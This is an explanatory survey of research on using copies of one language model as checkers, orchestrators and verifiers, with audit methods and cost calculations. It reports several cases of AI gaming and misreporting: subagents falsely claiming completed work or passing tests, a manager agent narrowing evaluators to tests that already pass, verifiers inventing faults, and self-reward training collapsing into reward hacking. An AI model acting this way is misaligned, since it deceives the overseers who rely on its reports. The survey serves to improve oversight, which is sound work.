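Both catch rates are higher than for the single reviews in Song's experiments. Comparing a claim with a log is easier than finding an unknown fault. However, GPT-6 Astra was probably not checking its own copies, and the same team wrote the classification and labelled the reports. An orchestrator would also need access to the record, which many systems withhold to keep the orchestrator's context short. It could save the record to a file and have a separate checker compare it with the report.

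### Faults in a chain of tasks

An error that an orchestrator accepts becomes an input to the next task. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied this by inserting faults into a chain of calculations in which each stage used the previous stage's result. The table shows how often three Claude models still reached the right final answer, with 30 runs for each model and fault.

| Inserted fault | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Haiku 4.5 |
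|---|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The instruction is ambiguous | 33% | 10% | 20% |
| Subagents' outputs conflict | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| False information pollutes the context | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The agent acts prematurely | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the tool failed, the models did the calculation themselves. Retrying did not help with polluted context, conflicting outputs or premature action, because the fault remained on the next attempt. In another test, the model received a trusted value from the previous stage and permission to correct any errors. It recovered in 67% of runs with faults other than tool failures. With permission alone, it recovered in only 8%, no better than with the ordinary methods.

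The arithmetic chain makes some of these results almost inevitable. Suppose the first stage should pass on 60, but a false entry in the context changes it to 70. The next stage has to add 8, so it correctly answers 78 for the number it received. It cannot tell that 70 is wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that errors spread through their chain partly by design. In ordinary work, a later subagent may notice that a price is absurd or that a source contradicts an earlier claim.

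Perfect recovery from tool failures is also easier in arithmetic than in other tasks, because a model can multiply two numbers without a calculator but can't work out a customer's balance when the database is down. Recovery from tool failures fell to 70% when the researchers just presented the same calculations as a loan application. A single Claude agent carried out every stage, and the faults were in its prompts, so the experiment did not test an orchestrator reading reports from separate subagents. It does show that permission to correct errors helps a model little when it has nothing to check its input against.

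### Where errors began in 95 failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied real failures instead of inserted ones. They used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs from two public collections, mostly of agent teams answering questions. For each run, Claude identified the earliest error that led to the failure and the step where the failure became visible.

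Across the 88 runs in the larger collection, the median distance between the two was 5.5 steps, about two-thirds of the run. The median was 18 steps in Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs specialised agents, and five in the shorter runs of CaptainAgent. An orchestrator that checks only the end result may therefore find a fault several steps after its cause, when other work already depends on it.

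In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure appeared, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the affected gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents often responded to problems by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

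That last result is less informative than it seems, because the study can show how detection fails but not how often it succeeds. Every run in the sample had failed, and Claude was looking for an error whose consequences reached the failure. An error that an agent had found and fully corrected would not have qualified.

No human checked the annotations, either. The public collection does include human labels for the decisive mistake in each run, and Claude's choice was within one step of the label in 59% of cases. Claude's choice and the label need not match, because the decisive mistake can come later than the first error.

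Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have found the error in 74% of the runs. The estimate is Claude's opinion, and nobody reran the tasks with such a judge to test it.

### Separating the agent that builds from the agent that evaluates

Developers often respond to these problems by not letting a worker approve its own work. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends treating a worker's report only as a sign that an attempt is ready for checking, and using independent evidence to decide whether the task is complete. She cites a set of trials in which one model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of the tasks.

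Some orchestration programs do not clearly distinguish the result of a real test run from a worker's claim that the tests passed. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) gives a schematic example in which the program accepts any report containing the text "tests: pass", even though the worker may have written that text without running the tests.

Wang, Paulsen and colleagues give the fullest account of a system built from copies of one model. Their system, Reboot, translates C programs into Rust. One agent translates, a second runs the tests and looks for cheating, a third reviews the code, and a manager decides which agent works next. All run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 but have different instructions and permissions. The manager, for example, can read the code but can't change it.

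Reboot translated six programs of 6,000 to 23,000 lines, and every translation passed all the tests the system had been given. But the translations passed between 62% and 92% of tests the system had not seen, so the separate evaluators had let many errors through. The original C program could have supplied the right output for any new input, but the evaluator's main job was to run the existing tests. The researchers did not try the system without its evaluators, so their results don't show how much the separation helped.

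This kind of review is already common outside experiments. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 public pull requests with an identifiable AI author and AI reviewer. In 208,145 of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. But only 8.8% of the AI-written pull requests identified in the study had a detectable AI review.

Three of the four products in the study left 58–65% more comments, on average, on their own pull requests than on those of other products. This doesn't support the idea that products approve their own work without scrutiny, but most of the difference came from a small number of pull requests with many comments, and the two groups of code were not matched. The study did not measure whether the reviews were correct. A product can also use several models, so the figures don't show how often a model reviewed work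 by a copy of itself.

### When the orchestrator's own instruction is wrong

Separating builders from evaluators doesn't help if both receive the same mistaken instruction. In another case from Stojanovska and colleagues, the user wanted the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel. GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of the song with that title, and the subagent correctly answered 2015. A checker that compared the answer with the instruction would have no grounds to reject it.

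The orchestrator's instructions were least reliable for recent books, where it most needed help. When GPT-5 added a description such as "novel" or "film" to its instructions, the description was right 93% of the time for older books, but only 6% of the time for books published after its training data ended. This was partly because the request was unclear. The researchers' example prompt asks for "the release year for each of the following" and lists titles without saying that they are books. But the single agent handled the same kind of request much better because it could see from the search results what each title was.

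Wang, Wen and colleagues found a cruder version of this in ten of the 95 failed runs. The manager gave its team a garbled task or a different one, and some verifiers then approved a solution to the wrong problem.

An orchestrator can also weaken the check. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues had their system translate its largest program in one piece instead of in stages. When the translator couldn't finish, the manager told the evaluators to examine only the tests that already passed. The program that enforced the order of the steps could confirm only that a validation step had taken place. As a safeguard, the system then ran everything again under a fresh copy of the manager, which did the same. The resulting translation passed 50 of the 83 tests.

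One remedy is to give the checker the user's original wording and have it compare that with both the instruction and the result. This would expose the swap from a novel to a song if the user had mentioned a book. It would not help if the request is ambiguous and every copy interprets it the same way, so an orchestrator that has to guess should either ask the user or label the guess as a guess when passing it on. Tests that define success should run from a fixed list that the orchestrator can't edit.

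### What a same-model orchestrator can see

The table applies to an orchestrator that has the subagents' reports and can ask for more. The table's answers are judgements, because no experiment has compared all six kinds of error in one system.

| Type of error | Can a same-model orchestrator see it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Sometimes, if it reads the work or has another copy repeat it | Moderate. In Song's experiment, reviews in new sessions found 27% of planted errors. Stojanovska and colleagues' figures imply that orchestrators challenged about one wrong answer in eleven. |
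| Contradictions between subagents | Yes, if both reports include the conflicting claims, but it may not know which is right | Weak. In *OrchestraBench*, three models reached the right answer in 0–10% of runs, on an arithmetic chain that did not measure whether they noticed the conflict. |
| Missing work | Yes, if it checks the files against a list of requirements; often not from the report alone | Moderate. Claims that incomplete work was complete were the largest group in Yang and colleagues' collection, at 32%. |
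| False reports | Rarely from the report alone, but often from the record of the work | Good for coding, though probably not from copies. GPT-6 Astra caught 60–87% of unfaithful claims when it had the record. |
| Shared misconceptions | Rarely, without a test or an outside source | Good, but indirect. Ding found questions on which GPT-4.1 gave consistent wrong answers under every participant's prompt. |
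| Bad instructions | Not by comparing the result with the instruction; perhaps by returning to the user's request | Moderate for the problem, from Stojanovska and colleagues and the Reboot case. Weak for the remedy, which neither study tested. |

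## Training a model to check its own work

Unlike an orchestrator, a developer can change a model's weights. Most of the failures of self-correction came from models that nobody had trained to correct their own work. A prompt can only elicit behaviors that a model already has, but training can add new ones, as it did when Tsui reduced the blind spot. It is hard to choose what to reward and to find something other than the model to judge whether a correction or verdict was right.

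### Why a model learns to leave its first answer alone

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, an early success in training a model to correct its own answers. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it reviewed its answers. The models are now old, but later methods face the same problem.

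Researchers first trained a model on examples of wrong solutions followed by right ones. Its second answers were at best 1.8 percentage points more accurate than its first. The model had learned to change very little, and the errors it had trained on differed from the ones it now made.

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch, because the model produces its own answers during training and the rewarded ones become more likely. But when the reward is for a correct second answer, the model can earn the same reward on the training problems by correcting a mistake or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. In the researchers' test, the model drifted towards repetition. Its first and second answers both became more accurate, but the gap in accuracy between them did not grow.

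SCoRe counters this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model, so it can earn more only by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second answer earns

$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1).$$

The table uses α = 2 as an illustration.

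| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the first | Reward for the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

A model could maximize these totals by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. That doesn't seem to have happened on the mathematics problems, where first answers became more accurate. The repair and break rates below are calculated from the paper's figures.

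| Model and task | First answer | Second answer | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, mathematics, before | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| The same, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, programming, before | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| The same, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 31.9% | 5.7% |

In mathematics, training improved the effect of revision on accuracy by 15.6 points, 14.4 of them because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. In programming, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers. Even after training, revision would lower the mathematics model's accuracy if its first answers were right more than about 86% of the time and it still corrected wrong answers and changed right ones at the same rates.

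Both stages of training contributed to the improvement. With the full method, the model's second answers to mathematics problems scored 4.4 points higher than its first answers. The gain fell to 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 points without the bonus. Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with voting, using 32 solutions per problem for each. A plain vote gained 7.4 points, and a vote with half of the solutions used for revisions gained 10.5. During training, a program compared mathematics answers with known ones and ran tests on code, but the trained model had no such help when it revised.

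### Learning when to give way

A model that has learned to revise may still accept a bad objection. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, applied SCoRe to the open models Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. The models' answers improved, but they still gave up correct answers when challenged about as often as before.

In the researchers' own method, the model answers, argues against its answer in a separate context, judges that argument, and answers again. The reward depends on both the answers and the judgment, which a program checks against known answers. The researchers then tested the models against 17 challengers, most of which the models had not faced in training.

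| Situation | Qwen3-8B, before and after | Gemma-2 9B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, challenger wrong: ended right | 53.3% → 88.9% | 25.1% → 89.5% |
| Model wrong, challenger right: ended right | 84.1% → 53.3% | 93.2% → 55.4% |

The trained models kept far more of their right answers, but they also rejected nearly half of the valid corrections. They still took challenges into account, because a model that ignored them would almost never have switched to the right answer. But the untrained worker might be a better choice when the orchestrator's checker is usually right.

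### Training a model to give verdicts

Getting better at solving problems does not necessarily make a model better at checking solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues trained small models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions. A program labelled the solutions using known answers. Half the solutions in each training batch were wrong, so a model could not do well by accepting everything. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on another model's solutions.

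| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The researchers conclude that learning to solve problems does little to improve a model's checking. The results for the two smaller models clearly support this, but the largest model's checking improved almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to judge. Training on verdicts alone also made all three models about as good at solving as training on solving did, and the largest then used only a quarter as many tokens per problem.

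### Who grades the grader

A proof has no final number for a program to compare with a known answer, so something has to judge the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first had human experts score a sample of machine-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score.

This left a loophole, because a verifier could predict the right score while inventing the faults. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an untrained checker that rightly marked the answer 54 as incorrect but ended its explanation by calling 54 correct.

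Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the verifier's analyses too, and trained a "meta-verifier" on those scores to judge whether the reported faults were real. They made its judgement part of the verifier's reward. The average quality score of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but those scores came from the meta-verifier, so they are not an independent measure.

The next step was to train the model that writes the proofs. Before this training, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. The researchers made it grade each proof it wrote, with the reward

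$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m,$$

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the score the model gave itself, and *m* is the quality of its self-assessment. A worthless proof that the model honestly scores 0, with a sound explanation, earns 0.24. The same proof presented as perfect earns nothing, and a perfect proof correctly assessed earns 1.

In the last two rounds of training, copies of the verifier replaced the experts who labelled proofs. Many runs of the verifier examined each new proof, and further runs checked the faults they reported. If these checks confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no run found a genuine fault, the proof was labelled correct. A flawed proof therefore enters the training data as correct if every copy misses the flaw. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed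 well with expert judgement, but they give no figures.

A single model wrote and checked the final proofs, and experts graded them. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. This is good evidence that a trained model can usefully check its copies' proofs, although the paper doesn't report how often the model catches errors.

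Proof assistants provide a more reliable check. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of an ordinary proof with a formal version, which the program Lean checks, and uses the result to label the ordinary step. The label can be wrong if the translation is inaccurate, but Lean's check does not depend on the model's mathematical judgment.

### Strict verifiers with a shared blind spot

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report the missing error rates for a similar system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. They had three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra judge each of 300 proofs eight times: the general release, one trained further on machine-written proofs and gradings, and one trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the reference verdicts.

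| Verifier | Votes needed to accept | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 68.4% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning version | 8 of 8 | 87.6% | 64.2% |
| Version trained on gradings | 8 of 8 | 95.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialised versions | 16 of 16 | 98.9% | 81.3% |
| Both specialised versions | 12 of 16 | 74.6% | 30.9% |

The extra training made the verifiers much stricter, but it isn't clear that it made them better at telling correct proofs from flawed ones. With the relaxed rule, the specialised pair performed much like the general release. But the researchers had chosen the 300 proofs partly by the specialised versions' own scores, which could hide an advantage.

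Strict grading suited this system because a wrongly rejected proof could still be revised, while accepting an incorrect proof ended the search. Even so, one proof received full marks in all 24 judgements although a counterexample refutes its conclusion.

The outside jury caught that error but missed others. At the 2026 Olympiad, the system's verifiers and the jury both put the score at about 32 points, while the official graders awarded 30. The verifiers and the jury had overrated the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which earned one point each.

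A grader's blind spots can also spread to other models through training. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) used DeepSeekMath-V2 to reward a different model's proofs and acknowledges that the rewards contain errors. The new model can learn to produce any flaw that DeepSeekMath-V2 regularly accepts.

### When the model's own vote is the reward

A developer can also train a model without outside answers by rewarding it for agreeing with itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) drew 32 answers to each mathematics problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and rewarded those that matched the most common one. If 20 answers are "12" and the rest are "15", the model learns to answer "12", whether or not 12 is correct.

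With two of three training sets, the model's best scores on new problems were about double its original score and matched those from training on known answers. With the third, harder set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which maximizes the reward because copies that always give the same answer always agree.

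*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a small Qwen3 model came to answer "1" to nearly every problem. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of problems whose answer is 1. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains why one answer can take over. A change to the weights that favours the same answer everywhere is rewarded on every problem, while a change specific to one problem is rewarded only on that problem.

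Wrong majority answers seem to cause the collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), training became stable when the researchers excluded wrong majority answers, though they needed the true answers to identify them. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of majority answers that are wrong rises sharply with difficulty, so the method is least trustworthy on hard problems, where developers are most likely to lack answers.

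Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- stopping when accuracy falls on a small labelled set, for which 1% of the training problems was enough;
- taking the majority answers from the original model once, instead of updating them during training;
- training only on the easiest third of the problems, which can be chosen by how strongly the answers agree.

The second remedy did about as well as constant updating at its best. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from making the model give its original majority answer more consistently.

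That makes copies less useful as checkers. In the two-attempt example, a model was wrong 90% of the time on 100 hard items and 5% of the time on 900 easier ones. Suppose training makes it always give its most common answer, and wrong answers to the same item still match. It then gets all the easier items right and all the hard ones wrong, so its errors fall from 135 to 100. Before training, a second copy exposed about 52 of the 135 errors, leaving 83 undetected. After training, the two copies always agree, so all 100 errors go undetected.

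### Checking during an answer and checking afterwards

Reasoning models already check their work as they write, without being asked. This can improve the answer, but it gives the orchestrator no separate verdict to act on, and the model is still relying on the assumptions that produced the answer. Much of this checking also leaves the answer unchanged. *First Try Matters* (2025) distinguishes reflections that confirm a model's first candidate answer from those that correct it, and reports that models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

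A separate check can use a new context, a tool or another source. The small verifier gains for reasoning models in Lu and colleagues' study suggest that a check without any of these may add little. A model that habitually reflects may also still revise poorly. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models had to write original test questions and then revise those that failed. Failed revisions usually repeated the original type of failure, which recurred in 85% of 567 attempts. Reasoning models gained about 4 points from revising and other models about 11, though the comparison covered only 64 sessions.

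### What training can do about shared misconceptions

Training against known answers can correct a false belief, because the reward penalizes answers based on it, and every copy then runs on the corrected weights. Rewarding agreement among copies can't correct a false belief they share. Refinements to majority voting reduce this problem, but as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

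Even when the answers are known, training usually concentrates on problems that the model sometimes solves. Chen and colleagues discarded problems on which every sampled answer was wrong. Moshkov and colleagues kept only those that the model solved in one to three of four attempts, and Abbasloo and Cheng also left out the problems that were hardest for their models. This makes sense because reinforcement learning has little to reinforce when no attempt succeeds. But these filters also remove the problems that every copy gets wrong because of a shared misconception. To correct such a misconception, a developer would have to add the missing knowledge to the training examples, and an orchestrator would have to add it to the checker's context.

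## Measuring a checker before relying on it

The catch rates in the experiments above range from zero to more than 99%, depending on the model, the task and the instructions, so an engineer can't use them to predict how well a particular checker will do on a particular worker's output. The engineer has to audit the checker by comparing its verdicts with the truth on a sample of real work.

### The audit

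1. Draw a random sample of the worker's recent outputs. The outputs that users complained about are a poor substitute, because they leave out the errors nobody noticed.
2. Find out which outputs are right from a source other than the model, such as a test suite, an official record or an expert. The people who label the outputs should not see the checker's verdicts, which could sway them.
3. Keep the right outputs in the sample. Without them the audit can't measure false alarms, and a checker that rejected everything would get a perfect score.
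4. Run the checker exactly as it will run in use, with the same model version, prompt, context, tools, reasoning setting and threshold.
5. Count misses and false alarms separately, and sort the wrong outputs by type of error.
6. Run the checker several times on each output and save every reply. Song had to exclude a run from the first review experiment for lack of proof that its findings were unedited model output.

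According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic similarly recommends that people running safety tests compare AI graders with human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document the configuration so that others can reproduce the result.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong, because a small change in the set-up can change the verdict. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges of whether AI responses broke the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how that company's models should behave. One response told a user that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without mentioning a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it judged the response against only the rule on regulated advice, but found none when it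 used the whole Model Spec, which includes that rule.

Such inconsistencies were almost always in the lenient direction, and in every model tested they increased with the number of rules. An engineer who tests a checker on one requirement at a time and then deploys it with a list of 40 will therefore probably overestimate its catch rate. Prompting for structured reasoning did not reliably help, but clearer rules and further training of the judge did.

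### Counting by type of error

Suppose the engineer labels 300 outputs and finds that 240 are right and 60 are wrong. The checker rejects 24 of the wrong ones and 24 of the right ones, so it has the same catch rate of 40% and false alarm rate of 10% as in the earlier examples. The wrong outputs might divide like this:

| Type of error | Wrong outputs | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 20 | 14 | 70% |
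| Missing work | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| False reports | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Shared misconceptions | 15 | 1 | 7% |
| All | 60 | 24 | 40% |

The overall catch rate depends on this mix of errors. If a new version of the worker stopped making slips, the checker would catch 10 of the remaining 40 errors, and its catch rate would fall from 40% to 25% even though the checker hadn't changed. This is a reason to repeat the audit whenever the worker changes.

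The engineer can label 132 outputs instead of 300 by taking the 48 that the checker rejected and a random third of the 252 it accepted. Labelling only the rejected outputs would reveal the false alarms but none of the misses. If 24 of the rejected outputs and 12 of the 84 sampled accepted outputs are wrong, then about 36 of the 252 accepted outputs are wrong, and the estimated catch rate is 24/(24 + 36), or 40%. Forgetting to multiply the 12 by three would give 24/(24 + 12), or 67%.

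### Tests that flatter a checker

Planted errors need no labelling, because the engineer already knows where they are. But a copy is likely to catch a larger share of them than of the worker's own errors, because it makes many of the same errors itself. Tsui's much lower recovery rates for models' own errors suggest this. An engineer can still use planted errors to find out quickly that a checker is broken, and to test whether it catches a rare, serious fault that a random sample might not contain.

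A fixed set of examples becomes less informative each time someone uses it to improve the checker. Suppose an engineer tries ten prompts on the same 60 wrong outputs, and every prompt has a true catch rate of 40%. Each score has a standard deviation of about six percentage points, so if the scores vary independently, the best of the ten will average about 50%. The engineer should choose the prompt using one set of outputs and measure its catch rate on another. Fixed examples also go out of date as the worker improves, and published ones may end up in a model's training data.

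Another model's outputs can't replace the worker's in the audit, because they are likely to contain fewer of the errors that the checker shares, and a weaker model's errors may be more obvious. They are still useful for comparison, since a baseline like the one Roytburg and colleagues used can show whether a checker is lenient towards its own model's errors or towards errors in general.

### How many wrong outputs an audit needs

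The 60 wrong outputs are a sample, and another 60 would give a somewhat different catch rate. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of wrong outputs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 24 catches out of 60, it runs from about 29% to 53%. For the false alarm rate, 24 out of 240, it runs from about 7% to 14%.

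| Wrong outputs | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate | Outputs to label if 20% are wrong | Outputs to label if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 22–61% | 100 | 400 |
| 60 | 24 | 29–53% | 300 | 1,200 |
| 240 | 96 | 34–46% | 1,200 | 4,800 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many wrong outputs. Auditing a good worker takes many labels, because most of the outputs labelled turn out to be right. The shortcut with 132 labels widens the interval to about 25–57%.

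A perfect score on a small sample can be misleading. A checker that misses 10% of errors has a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of catching 30 out of 30, so an audit with no misses in 30 can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 10%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate after *n* catches and no misses is 3/*n*. Claiming a miss rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 wrong outputs, all of them caught.

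### Repeated runs on the same output

Running the checker five times on each of the 60 wrong outputs produces 300 verdicts, but they aren't independent. If 120 are rejections, treating them as independent gives an interval of 35–46%, which is too narrow. If the correlation between verdicts on the same output is 0.8, the formula for the effective number of votes shows that five runs are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent runs. The audit then has the equivalent of 71 independent verdicts, and the interval is 29–52%, hardly narrower than with one run per output.

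Different outputs can also be related. Twenty patches to one code base may all depend on the same misunderstood convention, so an audit should cover many projects instead of many outputs from a few.

Running the checker several times on the same outputs shows whether its misses are systematic or random. If it misses the same 36 errors every time, more runs would not catch any more. If it has a 40% chance of catching each error on each run, three runs would catch 78% of them, provided an output is rejected when any run rejects it. But if false alarms are equally random, the false alarm rate would rise from 10% to 27%.

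### Whether the check is worth its cost

Even an accurately measured checker may cost more than it saves. With *b*, *c* and *f* again standing for the share right before checking, the catch rate and the false alarm rate, a check is worthwhile when

$$(1-b)\,c\,(L-R) > K + b f A.$$

*L* is the loss from a wrong output that nobody catches, *R* is the cost of redoing a wrong output, *K* is the cost of one check, and *A* is the cost of one false alarm. The rule assumes that redoing a wrong output fixes it. If redoing works only half the time, *L* should be halved.

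Suppose a check costs 10p, while rework and false alarms cost £1 each. The table compares a wrong product tag, which costs £2 to sort out later, with a wrong payment, which costs £200. The worker and checker are the same as in the audit.

| Per 100 outputs | Wrong tags | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided by 8 catches | £16 | £1,600 |
| 100 checks | −£10 | −£10 |
| Rework on 8 wrong outputs | −£8 | −£8 |
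| 8 false alarms | −£8 | −£8 |
| Net benefit | −£10 | +£1,574 |

The check breaks even when an uncaught error costs £3.25. Using the least favourable ends of both audit intervals raises the break-even point to about £4.80, and using the most favourable ends lowers it to about £2.50. Both decisions hold across that range, so this engineer does not need to label more outputs. If an error cost £4, the decision would be less certain because £4 falls within the range.

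The rule should compare the copy with every available alternative, not just with having no check. A positive net benefit doesn't make the copy good enough for payments, where it still misses 12 of the 20 wrong outputs, at a cost of £2,400. A human reviewer who charged £5 per output, caught 95% of errors and raised false alarms on 2% of correct outputs would have a net benefit of about £3,280, more than twice the copy's. For the tags, the same reviewer would have a net loss of about £480.

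### When agreement passes for accuracy

Checking whether copies agree takes much less work than checking whether they are right, and it is easy to report agreement as if it were accuracy. If a second copy of the checker judges the 300 outputs and gives the same verdict as the first on 290 of them, the copies agree 97% of the time. But the first copy's verdicts are right only 80% of the time, and it missed 36 of the 60 errors.

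κ removes the matches expected from chance but not those that come from shared errors. If each copy accepts 84% of outputs, independent verdicts would match 73% of the time. With observed agreement of 96.7%, κ is (0.967 − 0.731)/(1 − 0.731), or 0.88, which many researchers would call excellent agreement.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because when two copies give opposite verdicts, one of them must be wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their rate of disagreement. In the example, this minimum is only 1.7%, but the first copy's real error rate is 20%.

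Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, raises a related objection to a paper by Anthropic researchers that divided models' errors into a systematic part (bias) and a chance part (variance). The objection is that measuring bias requires a known right answer. If three copies give a report 8 out of 10 and an expert would give it 5, the variance is zero and the bias is three points, but an orchestrator without the expert's score has only three matching eights. The researchers also found that failures become more scattered as tasks get harder. This fits Althoubi's results, in which wrong answers matched least often on the hardest mathematics problems, and it suggests that disagreement is a better warning of error on hard tasks than on easy ones.

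### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

A company can also publish statistics based on its own models' ratings of its AI work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, presents an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs, using ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes levels from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic estimated from internal work records, including Slack messages, that 26% of the work was at AL4 in August, up from under 1%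 in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

About 64% of the work was therefore rated AL3, just below the level that counts as leading, and telling close direction from supervision takes judgement. If one in ten AL3 pieces had been wrongly rated AL4, with no other errors, the true share at AL4 would be about 19%. If instead one in ten AL4 pieces had been rated too low, it would be about 29%. The February figure suggests that few pieces were wrongly promoted then, but by August many more may have been close to the boundary.

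The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because some models favour their own work and others don't. If agents wrote part of the records, their tendency to overstate success could also inflate the ratings. Most of the unfaithful claims that Yang and colleagues collected overstated success.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. It also plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access to its internal systems and data so they can monitor measurements such as the 26% figure. Disclosure and outside access make validation possible, but they don't provide the error rates readers need to interpret that figure.

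Anthropic's earlier report *When AI builds itself* also used Claude as a judge. The researchers found moments in real work sessions when a person's choice of direction had sent the session off course. They gave Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had made the better suggestion. This design is sensible because the judge had evidence that the models making suggestions lacked. But the sample contained only moments when the person had chosen badly, so the comparison can't show who makes better suggestions in general.

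METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the earlier pace (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This estimate measures the speed of progress, so it can't confirm that Claude led 26% of the work. Staff also told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous AI contributions. That fits the absence of AL5 work but doesn't help to separate AL3 from AL4. Readers can't examine much of the basis for METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

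A good way to test the models' ratings would be to have people who weren't involved in the work read the full records of a random sample of tasks, including many that the models rated AL3 or AL4, and assign levels without seeing the models' ratings. Asking staff how much Claude contributes would not give a reliable standard for comparison. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.
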